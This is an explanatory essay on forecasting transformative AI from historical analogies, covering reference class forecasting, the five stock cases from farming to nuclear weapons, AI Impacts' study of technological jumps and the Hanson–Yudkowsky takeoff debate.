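# Forecasting Transformative AI from a Few Historical Cases

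## Forecasting from a handful of past cases

Forecasting by historical analogy means predicting a new event from the outcomes of similar past events. People who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) use it to estimate how fast AI will change the economy and how governments will respond. They often use the same few cases: the spread of farming, the industrial revolution, electrification, computing and nuclear weapons. The past case is called the analog, and the new case, here advanced AI or its effects, is called the target. Much of the debate concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It also concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or in which growth speeds up sharply because of AI.

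Forecasters have drawn very different predictions from this history. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treated the past as a series of long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before, and concluded that within a century the world economy might begin to double in weeks. The economists Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, compared AI with electricity and computers and estimated that it would raise annual productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points for a decade. The growth economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, describes both a scenario of rapid acceleration and one of "business as usual." US income per person grew by about 2 percent a year through the arrival of electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet, and in the "business as usual" scenario AI may simply be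 the latest idea that keeps growth at that rate.

Forecasters disagree partly because the trend they see depends on how far back they look. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, yet the growth of total world output has accelerated greatly over 10,000 years. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, go further and argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are mostly about how technology changes over time, and only secondarily about the technology itself. If they are right, learning more about AI will not settle these disputes, and forecasters need to handle the historical cases as carefully as they measure AI.

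### The inside view and the outside view

The method comes from the psychology of judgment. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information. Singular information describes the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information describes the outcomes of similar cases, such as how many copies novels usually sell. They found that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable.

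One result is the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long projects take. A builder finishes on time only if no delivery runs late, no workers strike and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance that at least one happens can be large. With ten independent problems, each with a 5 percent chance, it is about 40 percent. Few people notice this risk when every part of a plan seems sound.

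The inside view is a forecast based on the details and causes of the case at hand. The outside view ignores those details and is based on the statistics of similar cases. Kahneman and Tversky called these the "internal" and "external" approaches in 1977, and LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* notes that the meaning of "outside view" has since expanded. The outside view needs a reference class, a set of past cases that the forecaster treats as samples from the same process as the target.

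In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recounts a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they also said one day before the deadline, so their own experience would have given them a more accurate forecast. Planning in more detail did not help in a companion experiment. People who described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before.

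The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the idea into a procedure with three steps, which he calls reference class forecasting:

1. Identify a class of similar past projects, broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough for a true comparison.
2. Establish a probability distribution of outcomes for that class, from credible data on a sufficient number of projects.
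3. Place the new project in that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

Flyvbjerg illustrates the steps with a story of Kahneman's. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel guessed that it would need 18 to 30 months. An experienced member then tried to recall comparable teams. About 40 percent had given up, and none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast based on those teams a fluke. He argues for the outside view on the more general ground that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

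The outside view need not discard what the forecaster knows about the case. Kahneman and Tversky's original version had five steps, and the additional ones blend the two kinds of information:

forecast = class average + ρ × (first guess − class average)

Here ρ measures how well such guesses have predicted outcomes, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. If the publisher can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80 percent of the time, ρ is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. A publisher with no such skill should predict 4,000 for every book.

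Governments took up reference class forecasting for large building projects, where data are plentiful and errors are costly. Flyvbjerg reports that forecasts of rail costs were off by 44.7 percent on average and had not improved in 70 years. In 2004 the British transport department and Treasury adopted the method for large transport schemes. Its use has since spread, although Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues write in *Reference class forecasting* that questions about its validity and limits remain open.

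### Three cases instead of three hundred

Most of what makes the method work for students is missing when the target is AI. Yudkowsky gives the invented example of a file of more than 150 homework predictions and their results. The cases in the file are all about equally similar to one another, so a new student can be treated as another draw from a group that has already been sampled many times. Hanson's growth data, by contrast, contain only four cases (animal brains, hunting, farming and industry) spread over 550 million years, and these differ from one another far more than any two homework assignments do.

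When past cases are scarce, Flyvbjerg's requirements also conflict. A forecaster with several hundred railways can drop the unusual ones and still have a distribution. With only three growth transitions, dropping one removes a third of the evidence, and adding more cases means including events that look less like AI.

Small samples also mislead because they often look consistent. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict students' class standing from either a single B or an A and a C. The predictions were essentially the same, but people were much more confident in the prediction from the single B. Three past transitions that all point upward inspire similar confidence. In the studies Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, people gave ranges they were 98 percent sure contained the true value, but the value typically fell outside more than a quarter of the time. Weather forecasters avoided this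 error, probably because they see the same patterns repeatedly and soon learn what followed, which nobody can do with industrial revolutions.

Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes that lie outside all past experience, and transformative AI could be one. Kahneman and Tversky's argument for using it anyway is that a fallible forecaster who tries to predict the exceptional cases will catch a few but raise many false alarms. But they also describe some problems as essentially unique, with little or no relevant distributional information, such as predicting the date of an effective cure for leukemia. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether it is a problem of this kind or one where past cases are informative.

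Changing the measure can sometimes make past cases easier to compare. Kahneman and Tversky observe that development projects in different fields are hard to compare by cost but easier to compare by percentage overrun. AI forecasters also change the measure when they compare how many times faster growth became after each transition, or how many years passed between an invention and its effect on productivity.

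### The five stock cases

**Farming.** People lived off domesticated plants and animals for several thousand years before farming came to dominate the world economy, which Hanson dates to about 4700 B.C. The hunting economy had doubled roughly every 230,000 years, while the farming economy doubled every 860 years. AI forecasters take from this case the idea that a new way of producing things can multiply the growth rate of the whole economy, here by a factor of more than 250. The earliest figures are uncertain because Hanson had to infer output from population and took the oldest population numbers from a few genetic estimates.

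**Industry.** In the same model, growth sped up again around 1730, to a doubling every 58 years, and again around 1903, to a doubling every 15 years. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam power came only after 1830, because the industries that first used it made up a small fraction of the economy. Wages did not keep pace with output per worker until after the middle of the nineteenth century. Forecasters who expect a fast AI takeoff count the industrial revolution as another acceleration in growth, while those who expect a slow one point to the decades it took for steam power to produce gains.

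**Electrification.** Steam, electricity and computers are the standard examples of general-purpose technologies, which are used across most of the economy and prompt further inventions. *AI and the Economy* (2026) adds continuous improvement as a defining trait and argues that AI has all three traits. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, but Aghion and Bunel put the productivity gains about thirty years after the invention. Early factories drove their machines from one long rotating shaft, so similar machines had to stand side by side, and the dynamo did little to change that layout. From the 1910s, small motors let each machine run on its own. Owners could then rearrange the floor, and the assembly line followed. The historian Paul David called factory electrification "a long-delayed and far from automatic business", a line that Rinehart (2026) quoted in testimony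 to the US Senate. AI forecasters conclude from this history that the gains from a new technology are delayed because firms have to reorganize first. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

**Computing.** Computers spread through the economy in the late twentieth century, but for years the productivity figures showed no clear gain. According to Aghion and Bunel, US productivity growth picked up between 1996 and 2007 and then fell back. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) discusses an essay in which Jones notes that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive. Jones attributes this to weak links, the tasks that do not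 improve and so limit the gains from those that do. Kishtainy is more hopeful because computing raised productivity faster than steam had, which suggests that AI may work faster than the older technologies, though its effect will not necessarily be as dramatic as its boosters expect.

**Nuclear weapons.** Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945. Soon afterwards it proposed, in the Baruch Plan, that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came later, when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. A forecaster can learn little about growth rates from this case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use it to think about secrecy, arms races and the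 prospects for treaties. Critics object that a bomb is a narrow military device, while AI is a general-purpose technology. Hatz replies that much of this work does not depend on the two being closely alike, since it is also useful to find that a policy would fail for AI because of the differences.

### What is already visible in late 2026

Unlike the leukemia cure of 1977, the development being forecast here is already partly observable. Jones reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam, and stronger models have followed. Effects in single workplaces are also measurable. Aghion and Bunel cite a study of a US customer service firm in which workers with an AI assistant became 14 percent more productive in the first month and about 25 percent more after three. Effects on the whole economy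 are harder to detect. Syverson (2026), writing in August, could not yet be certain whether AI was having any, because AI is so new and productivity so hard to measure. A forecaster can therefore observe what AI systems do and how some firms use them, but still depends heavily on analogs to predict growth.

### The order of the work

The forecaster first states the question, with a quantity and a date, and lists the candidate cases before working out what they imply. The forecaster then chooses between rival reference classes and tests how closely each analog resembles AI in the respects that matter for the question. The next step is to calculate what range of outcomes two, three or four cases can support, first for the speed of growth and then for productivity. Finally, the forecaster checks how earlier forecasts from analogs turned out and decides how much weight to give the new forecast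 alongside direct evidence about AI.

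## Stating the question and listing the cases

A forecaster needs a precise question to decide which past cases to use, and "How fast will AI change the world?" is too loose. "Will world output double within any four-year period before 2050?" is about the growth of the whole economy, so the relevant cases are earlier accelerations, such as the spread of farming. Steam, electricity and computers are the cases for "How much will AI add to annual US productivity growth between 2027 and 2036?" because that question is about the effect of one technology. Farming can't be used for the second question because nobody knows how output per hour changed over any ten-year period around 4700 B.C.

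The number of cases changes with the question:

| Quantity to predict | What counts as one case | Cases available |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of the world economy | A shift to a faster period of growth | Two or three |
| Productivity gain | A general-purpose technology | From two or three to about two dozen |
| Time to adoption | The arrival of one technology in one country | Hundreds |
| Size of a sudden jump | A measured trend, such as the size of the largest ship | 38 in the main study |
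| Prospects for international control | An attempt to restrict a dangerous technology by agreement | Few, nuclear weapons above all |

Whether an invention looks like a large advance can depend on the measure. AI Impacts (2015), a project that collects historical data to help forecast AI, estimated that the first nuclear weapons increased the energy released per unit weight of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. It found no clear advance in cost-effectiveness.

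Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive need yet another list. Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines* gives ambitious technologies and notable mathematical conjectures as examples. People worked on these without knowing how long success would take, so they are useful for estimating a date. They provide little evidence about what happens to the economy afterwards.

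### How definitions change the count

Two forecasters who agree on the question can disagree about how many cases there are. Hanson's list has three growth modes (periods of steady growth) if it starts with human hunters and four if it starts with the growth of animal brains. Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2023) studies total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labor and capital do not explain. In Philippon's model, the increments in productivity became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In Hanson's model, growth accelerated around 1730 and 1903. The two lists share no dates, although both come from fitting curves to data.

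The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, points out that Philippon's dates come from statistical tests and are only presumed to be linked to particular technologies. Railroads fit 1830 and factory electrification fits the 1930s, but 1650 has no clear match. Philippon also suggests that such breaks may arrive at random, with a roughly 0.5 to 1 percent chance each year. That would mean a 5 to 10 percent chance of a new break in any decade, regardless of developments in AI.

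Lists of technologies vary even more. The economist Carlota Perez counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s, the latest being information technology. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey write in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that economists who study general-purpose technologies are split. Some accept only two or three since the industrial revolution: steam, electricity and, with more dispute, information technology. Others, including Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey themselves, accept many more. Their earlier book, *Economic Transformations*, counts about two dozen over 10,000 years.

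Much of the difference comes from a few words in the definition. Bekar and colleagues offer one definition in which a general-purpose technology "has many uses" across most of the economy, but they prefer another that only requires it to be "widely used" there. The looser wording admits the printing press, the three-masted sailing ship, the railroad, the motor vehicle and the airplane, each of which does one kind of job for almost everyone. It also lets economists study how several such technologies interact, which is hard when the list has only one per era.

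The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to form a class. He observes that the cotton gin had one purpose and arguably large effects, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes and hardly any effect on productivity. Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen fails their test because it has many close substitutes, whereas most things that run on electricity could not run on anything else. They concede that the boundary is a matter of degree. A forecaster who uses the longer list gets more cases, but some of them, like the sailing ship, look much less like AI than the computer does.

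The date when a technology starts to count as general-purpose also needs a definition. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, with no obvious moment of change in between. For electricity, they report that Jovanovic and Rousseau chose the years 1894 to 1930, while Bekar and colleagues' own book had stressed the practical dynamo of 1867. A forecaster estimating how long AI's gains will take could reasonably count from either 1867 or 1894, but the delay is 27 years longer when counted from 1867.

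### The technologies that memory leaves out

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases by the result the forecaster is trying to predict. Lists drawn from memory nearly always have this fault, because people remember the technologies that changed the world and forget the ones that experts wrongly expected to change it.

Suppose that over two centuries, well-informed people expected 20 technologies to remake the economy, and 5 of the technologies did. A forecaster who remembers only those 5 will conclude that such technologies always succeed, when the true rate was one in four. The forecaster will also underestimate delays, because they won't think to count a technology that has been "almost ready" for 80 years.

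Hydrogen fuel cells are one omission from the usual lists of analogs for AI. According to Bekar and colleagues, they have many of the characteristics that could have made them a general-purpose technology, but nobody has made them efficient enough for most of the economy to adopt.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never enough demand. It ran at a loss for years until its owners sold it for laying telegraph cable, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. A list of the great advances in transport would probably include the railroad and the airplane but not this ship, although its size was a far sharper break with the past than most famous inventions were.

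Lasers are missing for a different reason. They succeeded, and astronomers, shops and hospitals all use them. Bekar and colleagues count them as a general-purpose technology that did not disrupt the economy, because firms could fit lasers into their existing ways of working. A forecaster who thinks only of steam and electricity will conclude that every general-purpose technology disrupts the economy.

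A definition can introduce the same error. Jovanovic and Rousseau define a general-purpose technology as one "important enough to have a protracted aggregate impact." Every item on a list based on this definition will have had a large effect on the economy, so the list cannot show how often such effects occur. Bekar and colleagues therefore define the class by its technological features and do not require a large economic effect, which lets them include lasers.

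Their definition does not remove the problem entirely, since it still requires wide use and so excludes fuel cells. Their list can help forecast what happens to an economy after a technology has spread through most of it, but not how often promising technologies spread that far. The list is enough for forecasting AI only if the forecaster already assumes AI will be widely used.

### AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps

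AI Impacts tried to measure how often technologies leap far ahead of their previous trend, rather than rely on remembered examples, because a leap of that kind in AI would leave people little time to prepare. Its researchers asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora and searched for images of graphs with abrupt changes. According to *Discover*, they also offered rewards of $50 to $500 for strong examples. They collected about ninety suggestions, of which around fifty remained unexamined or unfinished.

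AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out how they measured a jump:

jump in years = (new progress ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last data point

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers recorded every jump of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. Grace then judged whether each was "robust", meaning that it clearly departed from the earlier trend and did not merely look large because the data were sparse or noisy.

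In 38 trends, Grace found ten events that caused large, robust jumps:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in the height of structures
- the *Great Eastern*, in the size of ships
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, in the speed of a short message
- the first nonstop transatlantic flight, in the speed of crossing the ocean
- the George Washington Bridge, in the length of a span
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, in the altitude of a man-made object
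- the first nuclear weapons, in the power of explosives
- the first intercontinental missile, in the speed of delivering a weapon
- a ceramic superconductor of 1987, in the temperature at which materials lose all electrical resistance

Another 53 events caused smaller or less certain jumps. Few people would have produced this list from memory. It includes the Paris Gun, which achieved little as a weapon, and the first telegraph cable, which worked for about a month. Some of the most celebrated inventions are missing. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in US deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. Eli Whitney's cotton gin may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the data are poor, and two obscure earlier gins appear to have brought much larger jumps. After the printing press, the number of books grew faster, but there was no clear jump at the start.

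Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers measured jumps by a rule but had no formal procedure for choosing trends, and they looked for ones that seemed likely to contain jumps. The 32 percent is therefore not an estimate of AI's chance of such a jump. Grace says the figure could at best inform an upper bound for an arbitrary trend.

It also covers each trend's whole recorded history, which can span centuries. The average rate was about 0.1 percent per trend per year, or roughly 1 percent per decade. A forecaster should therefore start from a much lower number when asking whether AI will jump in the next ten years than when asking whether it will jump at some point in its history.

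The choice of measure matters just as much. AI Impacts separated features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures of its performance, which are closer to what the product is for. Large jumps, robust or not, appeared in 11 of the 16 features and none of the six performance measures. Builders can make one feature extreme by sacrificing others, as the makers of the Paris Gun sacrificed accuracy. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no jump of even ten years, but two trends are too few to settle much.

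The assumed shape of the trend can also create or remove a jump. AI Impacts normally extended past progress as a straight line or an exponential curve, which put the *Great Eastern* about 400 years ahead of the trend. But the size of British warships, which stood in for ships in general, had been growing faster than exponentially. When the researchers fitted a faster-than-exponential curve, the jump shrank to 11 or 13 years.

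In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere dealt with the sampling problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about sudden jumps. Sempere judged that 19 of the technologies had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the jumps were big, which is 24 percent of the 50 technologies. If a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the rate falls to 4 in 50, or 8 percent, a quarter of the rate in AI Impacts' own sample.

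Sempere's list is fairer, but the judgments are rougher because they rest mostly on reading each technology's Wikipedia article. The assumption that a third would pass is also a guess. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the project had studied eight of the same technologies and confirmed large jumps in three, though these were broad categories, in which it is easier to find at least one jump. Wikipedia's editors were also biased, probably toward technologies that turned out to matter.

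Another reader objected to the whole exercise, arguing that almost any development looks smooth to someone who digs through enough records afterwards, and that what matters is whether it surprised the people it affected. European ships may have improved steadily, but the Aztecs did not experience them that way. The objection is about how much warning governments and the public get, a different question that AI Impacts' data do not address.

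### Splitting one case into many

A forecaster with too few technologies can also split each one by country or industry. Electricity reached different countries in different decades, so its adoption can count as dozens of cases instead of one. Textile mills and steelworks can also count as separate cases of electrification.

The best-known data of this kind come from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), which covers 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, telephones, electricity, cars and the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. Records of when each country first used a technology are often missing, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of the technology's later growth. In their model, use of a technology grows quickly after it arrives and then slows, so of two countries, the one where growth is slowing more sharply must have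 adopted it more recently. For steam and motor ships, they estimate adoption dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

They had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs. They discarded a little under a third of these because the estimate put adoption more than ten years before the invention, and about 50 more because the estimates were too imprecise. That left 836 estimates, including one for the United States for each technology. The average lag between invention and adoption was 47 years, or 45 in the version published in 2010. On average, a technology invented ten years later than another had a lag 4.3 years shorter, and lags began shortening long before computers.

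A sample of this size is good for comparing countries. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries rank in much the same order from one technology to the next, so past rankings are a reasonable guide to which countries will take up AI early. But the rankings can change. Hong Kong, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan were slow to adopt technologies invented before 1950 but adopted later ones about as fast as the rich countries did.

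The sample for predicting how quickly AI will spread is much smaller than it looks. Comin and Hobijn attribute 54 percent of the variation in adoption lags to differences between technologies and only 18 percent to differences between countries. A forecaster therefore most needs to know whether AI is a fast or a slow technology, and the data contain only 15 technologies to judge from, however many countries adopted each. Electricity, for instance, is one example even though a later study reports that 73 countries adopted it.

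*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, the later study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extends the data to 31 technologies in 139 countries. Its average lags range from 117 years for mechanical spindles, invented in 1779, to 2 years for 4G mobile networks, introduced in 2009. Some newer technologies still had long lags. Solar power took 56 years from the silicon cell of 1954, and electric cars took 37 years from a General Motors prototype of 1973. The figure for electric cars depends heavily on the starting date, since people were already driving them before 1900.

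The trend towards shorter lags is also hard to extend to AI because it would eventually produce negative lags, which are impossible. Fink and colleagues put the average lag for the personal computer, which they date to 1973, at 14 years. If lags kept falling by 4.3 years per decade from there, they would reach zero for technologies invented around 2006. Comin and Hobijn themselves say the trend cannot continue forever.

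Splitting the cases also doesn't correct for selection on the outcome. Among older technologies, Fink and colleagues included only major ones that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. Their data can show how long successful technologies took, but a forecaster would also need data on failures to estimate the chance that a new technology succeeds.

A short adoption lag also doesn't imply a quick economic gain. Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that over two centuries, poor countries came to adopt new technologies sooner after rich countries did, but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. AI's adoption lag could be close to zero, since anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot on the day of its release, but firms could still need decades to reorganize around it.

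### A procedure for building the list

These problems are easier to avoid before the forecaster knows what the cases imply. A forecaster who has already seen that electricity took thirty years and some other technology took five will find reasons to prefer one of them. The following order makes that harder:

1. **Fix the question.** Write down the quantity, the place, the dates and the data that will settle the answer. "AI's effect on productivity" is too loose, while "average annual growth in US output per hour from 2027 to 2036" will do.
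2. **Write the inclusion rule.** Use only facts that people could have known before the outcome. "Technologies that transformed the economy" fails this test. "Technologies that firms in at least five industries were buying within ten years of the first sale" passes it, and it describes a stage at which someone could actually have made a forecast.
3. **List every case that meets the rule.** Start from a catalog that someone compiled for another purpose, as Sempere did, and search separately for disappointments, because catalogs tend to miss them. Keep a note of each case that the rule excludes, so that others can check whether the exclusions all point the same way.
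4. **Only then look at the outcomes.** Cases without an outcome yet stay on the list as undecided. Nanotechnology is one candidate, since writers saw its potential in the 1990s and Bekar and colleagues still called it "emerging" some twenty years later. If the results make a case look like a mistake, the forecaster should report the answer both with it and without it.

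## Choosing between rival reference classes

Even a forecaster who lists cases carefully has to choose between lists, because the same event can belong on several. A forecaster could group advanced AI with past accelerations in growth, with general-purpose technologies, or with the many failed predictions of a new age, and each grouping leads to a different forecast. Yudkowsky calls a dispute "reference class tennis" when each side names a different reference class and neither can show that its own is right.

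### The singularity dispute of 2008 to 2010

The name comes from an argument about the "singularity", a loose word for a sudden, radical change caused by technology. Yudkowsky usually took it to mean an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design, uses its greater ability to improve the design again, and soon far exceeds human ability.

In *Outside View of Singularity* (June 2008), Hanson complained that nearly everyone who wrote about the singularity imagined in detail how it might happen and forgot how quickly errors build up in such reasoning. Hanson looked instead at past jumps in growth, from animal brains to industry, which suggested another jump within about a century.

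Hanson also used this class to predict who would gain. Hanson argued that the pioneers' advantage over everyone else had shrunk with each past jump, partly because people had become better at sharing information. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, although Western Europe gained a good deal on other regions. Hanson therefore expected only moderate inequality after the next jump, whereas some people feared that a single AI in a basement could outgrow the rest of the world within weeks. Hanson ended the post by warning that people would find excuses for treating AI as an exception, as they had for internet companies during the dotcom boom.

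Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the matter at length on the blog they then shared. Their posts later appeared as a book, with a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate.

Taw, a user of the forum LessWrong, instead put the singularity among "beliefs in coming of a new world". Taw counted a success rate of 0 percent for this class and concluded that nobody should take the singularity seriously. Other users disputed the count. The industrial revolution did bring a new world, and some of the people who built it expected it to. Predictions of human extinction can also never count as successes, since nobody would be left to record them. Unlike Hanson's class, taw's consists of beliefs rather than events. It may show how far to trust people who expect a new age, but it holds no information about what a self-improving AI would do.

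Yudkowsky replied by assigning taw's skepticism to the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which also has a success rate of zero. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he added that if forced to choose a reference class, he would put self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design. Both introduced a new and much faster way of producing complex things. Yudkowsky (2013) compares the speeds of evolution and human design in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. A mutation that improves an animal's fitness by 3 percent needs about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of working parts in a day. A forecast that either change would leave things much as before would have been badly wrong.

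Yudkowsky did not think this class settled anything, because people can defend any of the three after the event. If one AI gets far ahead of the rest of the world, they will say it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say AI resembled farming, and if little happens, they will say the excitement resembled a failed prophecy. The right class will look obvious only because everyone will know the outcome. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes, even if that produced only vague predictions, for example that some AI would eventually improve itself much faster than the surrounding economy grew.

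Causal stories are also easy to fit after the event, and people disagree about which causes matter. Yudkowsky's defense is that two people with different causal models can make progress by breaking the models into parts and checking the parts against evidence. He did not know what two people with different reference classes should do next.

### Hanson's replies

Hanson denied that he had tried to end the argument, saying he had spent far more time on Yudkowsky's reasons than on the single projection from past growth, and had kept discussing them long after June 2008. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson did not usually cut off debate, but maintained that he had done so in the 2008 post by treating further argument as a wish to show off inside knowledge.

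Hanson's more substantial reply was about abstractions, the general categories forecasters use to describe events. Outside views tend to use categories that people already know how to measure, such as output or population. Inside views use ones that are harder to observe, such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement", and need longer chains of inference. Hanson thinks new categories should first prove useful on familiar problems, where mistakes are easy to spot.

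Yudkowsky asked how the discussion could continue once Hanson had declared his own categories closer to the surface, or whether Hanson had then simply won. Yudkowsky suggested removing the labels. Instead of saying that a "growth mode" began, the forecaster would say that people in a few places started to plant crops and that their numbers then grew much faster. He thought that facts stated this way implied little about an AI rewriting its own code. Hanson answered that they should compare the possible categories openly, asking how reliable and how ambiguous each one is and how well people have done when they used it before.

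In a later post, *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson wrote that farming and industry supplied only "a useful if weak data-driven prior", meaning a starting estimate to revise as other evidence comes in. He denied treating them as the one true analogy. Over the last few million years, he argued, dozens of influences on growth had come and gone, yet growth had made a large and lasting jump only three times. An AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more influence, and most do not cause a jump. Hanson would change his mind if this ability proved unusually powerful when analyzed with the categories that economists use to study growth.

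This is a good argument against assuming that any new influence will transform growth. It is weaker against Yudkowsky, who thought self-redesign would change the process behind all the other influences. Hanson acknowledged that the disagreement came down to a judgment about which changes count as "basic". The two had moved from arguing about which past events AI resembles to arguing about which categories to use for the comparison.

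### The philosophers' version of the problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem and have discussed it since the nineteenth century. It arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome is more common in one than in the other.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss an example from legal philosophy. In an adapted version, 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 20 of them pay. Ten of those present are former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid. Three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The chance that Alfred sneaked in depends on the class:

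| Alfred as a member of | Chance that Alfred did not pay |
|---|---|
| everyone at the rodeo | 98 percent |
| former Boy Scouts | 10 percent |
| Canadians | 33 percent |

All three figures are correct for their classes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which rules out the whole crowd. But neither of the other two classes contains the other, so his advice doesn't determine which to use. Reichenbach thought that no formal rule could help in such cases and that the only remedy was to learn more about the people who belong to both classes.

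More data of the same kind would make the three percentages more precise, but they would still differ. Data on a large group of Canadian former Boy Scouts would settle this conflict, but Alfred might also be a farmer or a regular visitor, and each such fact would create new classes with different percentages. A forecaster who keeps narrowing the class eventually reaches one that contains only Alfred and has no statistics.

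Redefining "probability" does not easily solve the problem either. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem extends well beyond theories that define probability as a frequency. People who define it as a degree of belief still have to decide which facts about Alfred should guide that belief.

Roth and Tolbert show that the problem becomes easier when someone makes many predictions. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict each patient's chance of returning within 12 weeks. For the same 1,000 patients, one model predicts 30 percent and the other 60 percent. The hospital can treat those patients as a reference class and count how many return. If about 600 do, the first model is wrong and its makers can correct it. So two models that both fit the evidence cannot keep disagreeing about a large share of patients.

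Forecasters could use this method for questions about AI that cover many cases, such as how quickly each of several hundred industries adopts it. A takeoff would probably happen only once, so it presents the same problem as Alfred's case.

### Using causes to choose a class

Reference classes work when cases that look alike also share the underlying causes of their outcomes. For example, this year's Christmas shopping resembles last year's because the same person is doing it with the same habits. A forecaster who knows the causes can therefore sometimes tell which class to use.

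*The Outside View isn't magic* (2017) illustrates this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Schools that receive money for higher test scores find ways to raise the scores without teaching children more. A forecaster who had only a list of such failures might argue endlessly about whether a central bank's target for the economy belongs on it. A forecaster who knew that targets fail when the people who stand to gain can manipulate the measure could settle the question. No single shoe factory can noticeably change national output, so the bank's target doesn't belong on the list.

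The same post argues that Hanson's jumps lack a shared cause of this sort. Farming and industry each had causes specific to their time and place, so a new archive about the industrial revolution would not change anyone's view of how farming began. A reader replied that a large enough archive might change it, and that several of the jumps may have come from better ways of spreading innovations, which Hanson also suspects. If so, the jumps form a proper class, and a forecaster should ask whether AI will also change how innovations spread.

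Understanding the causes of a well-established pattern can also give a reason to expect it to break. Yudkowsky (2013) borrows an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. In the postwar United States, inflation tended to be higher when unemployment was lower. This looked like a dependable trade-off, and it held while the Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Federal Reserve accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that economists should model the behavior that produces such a pattern before predicting how a new policy would affect it.

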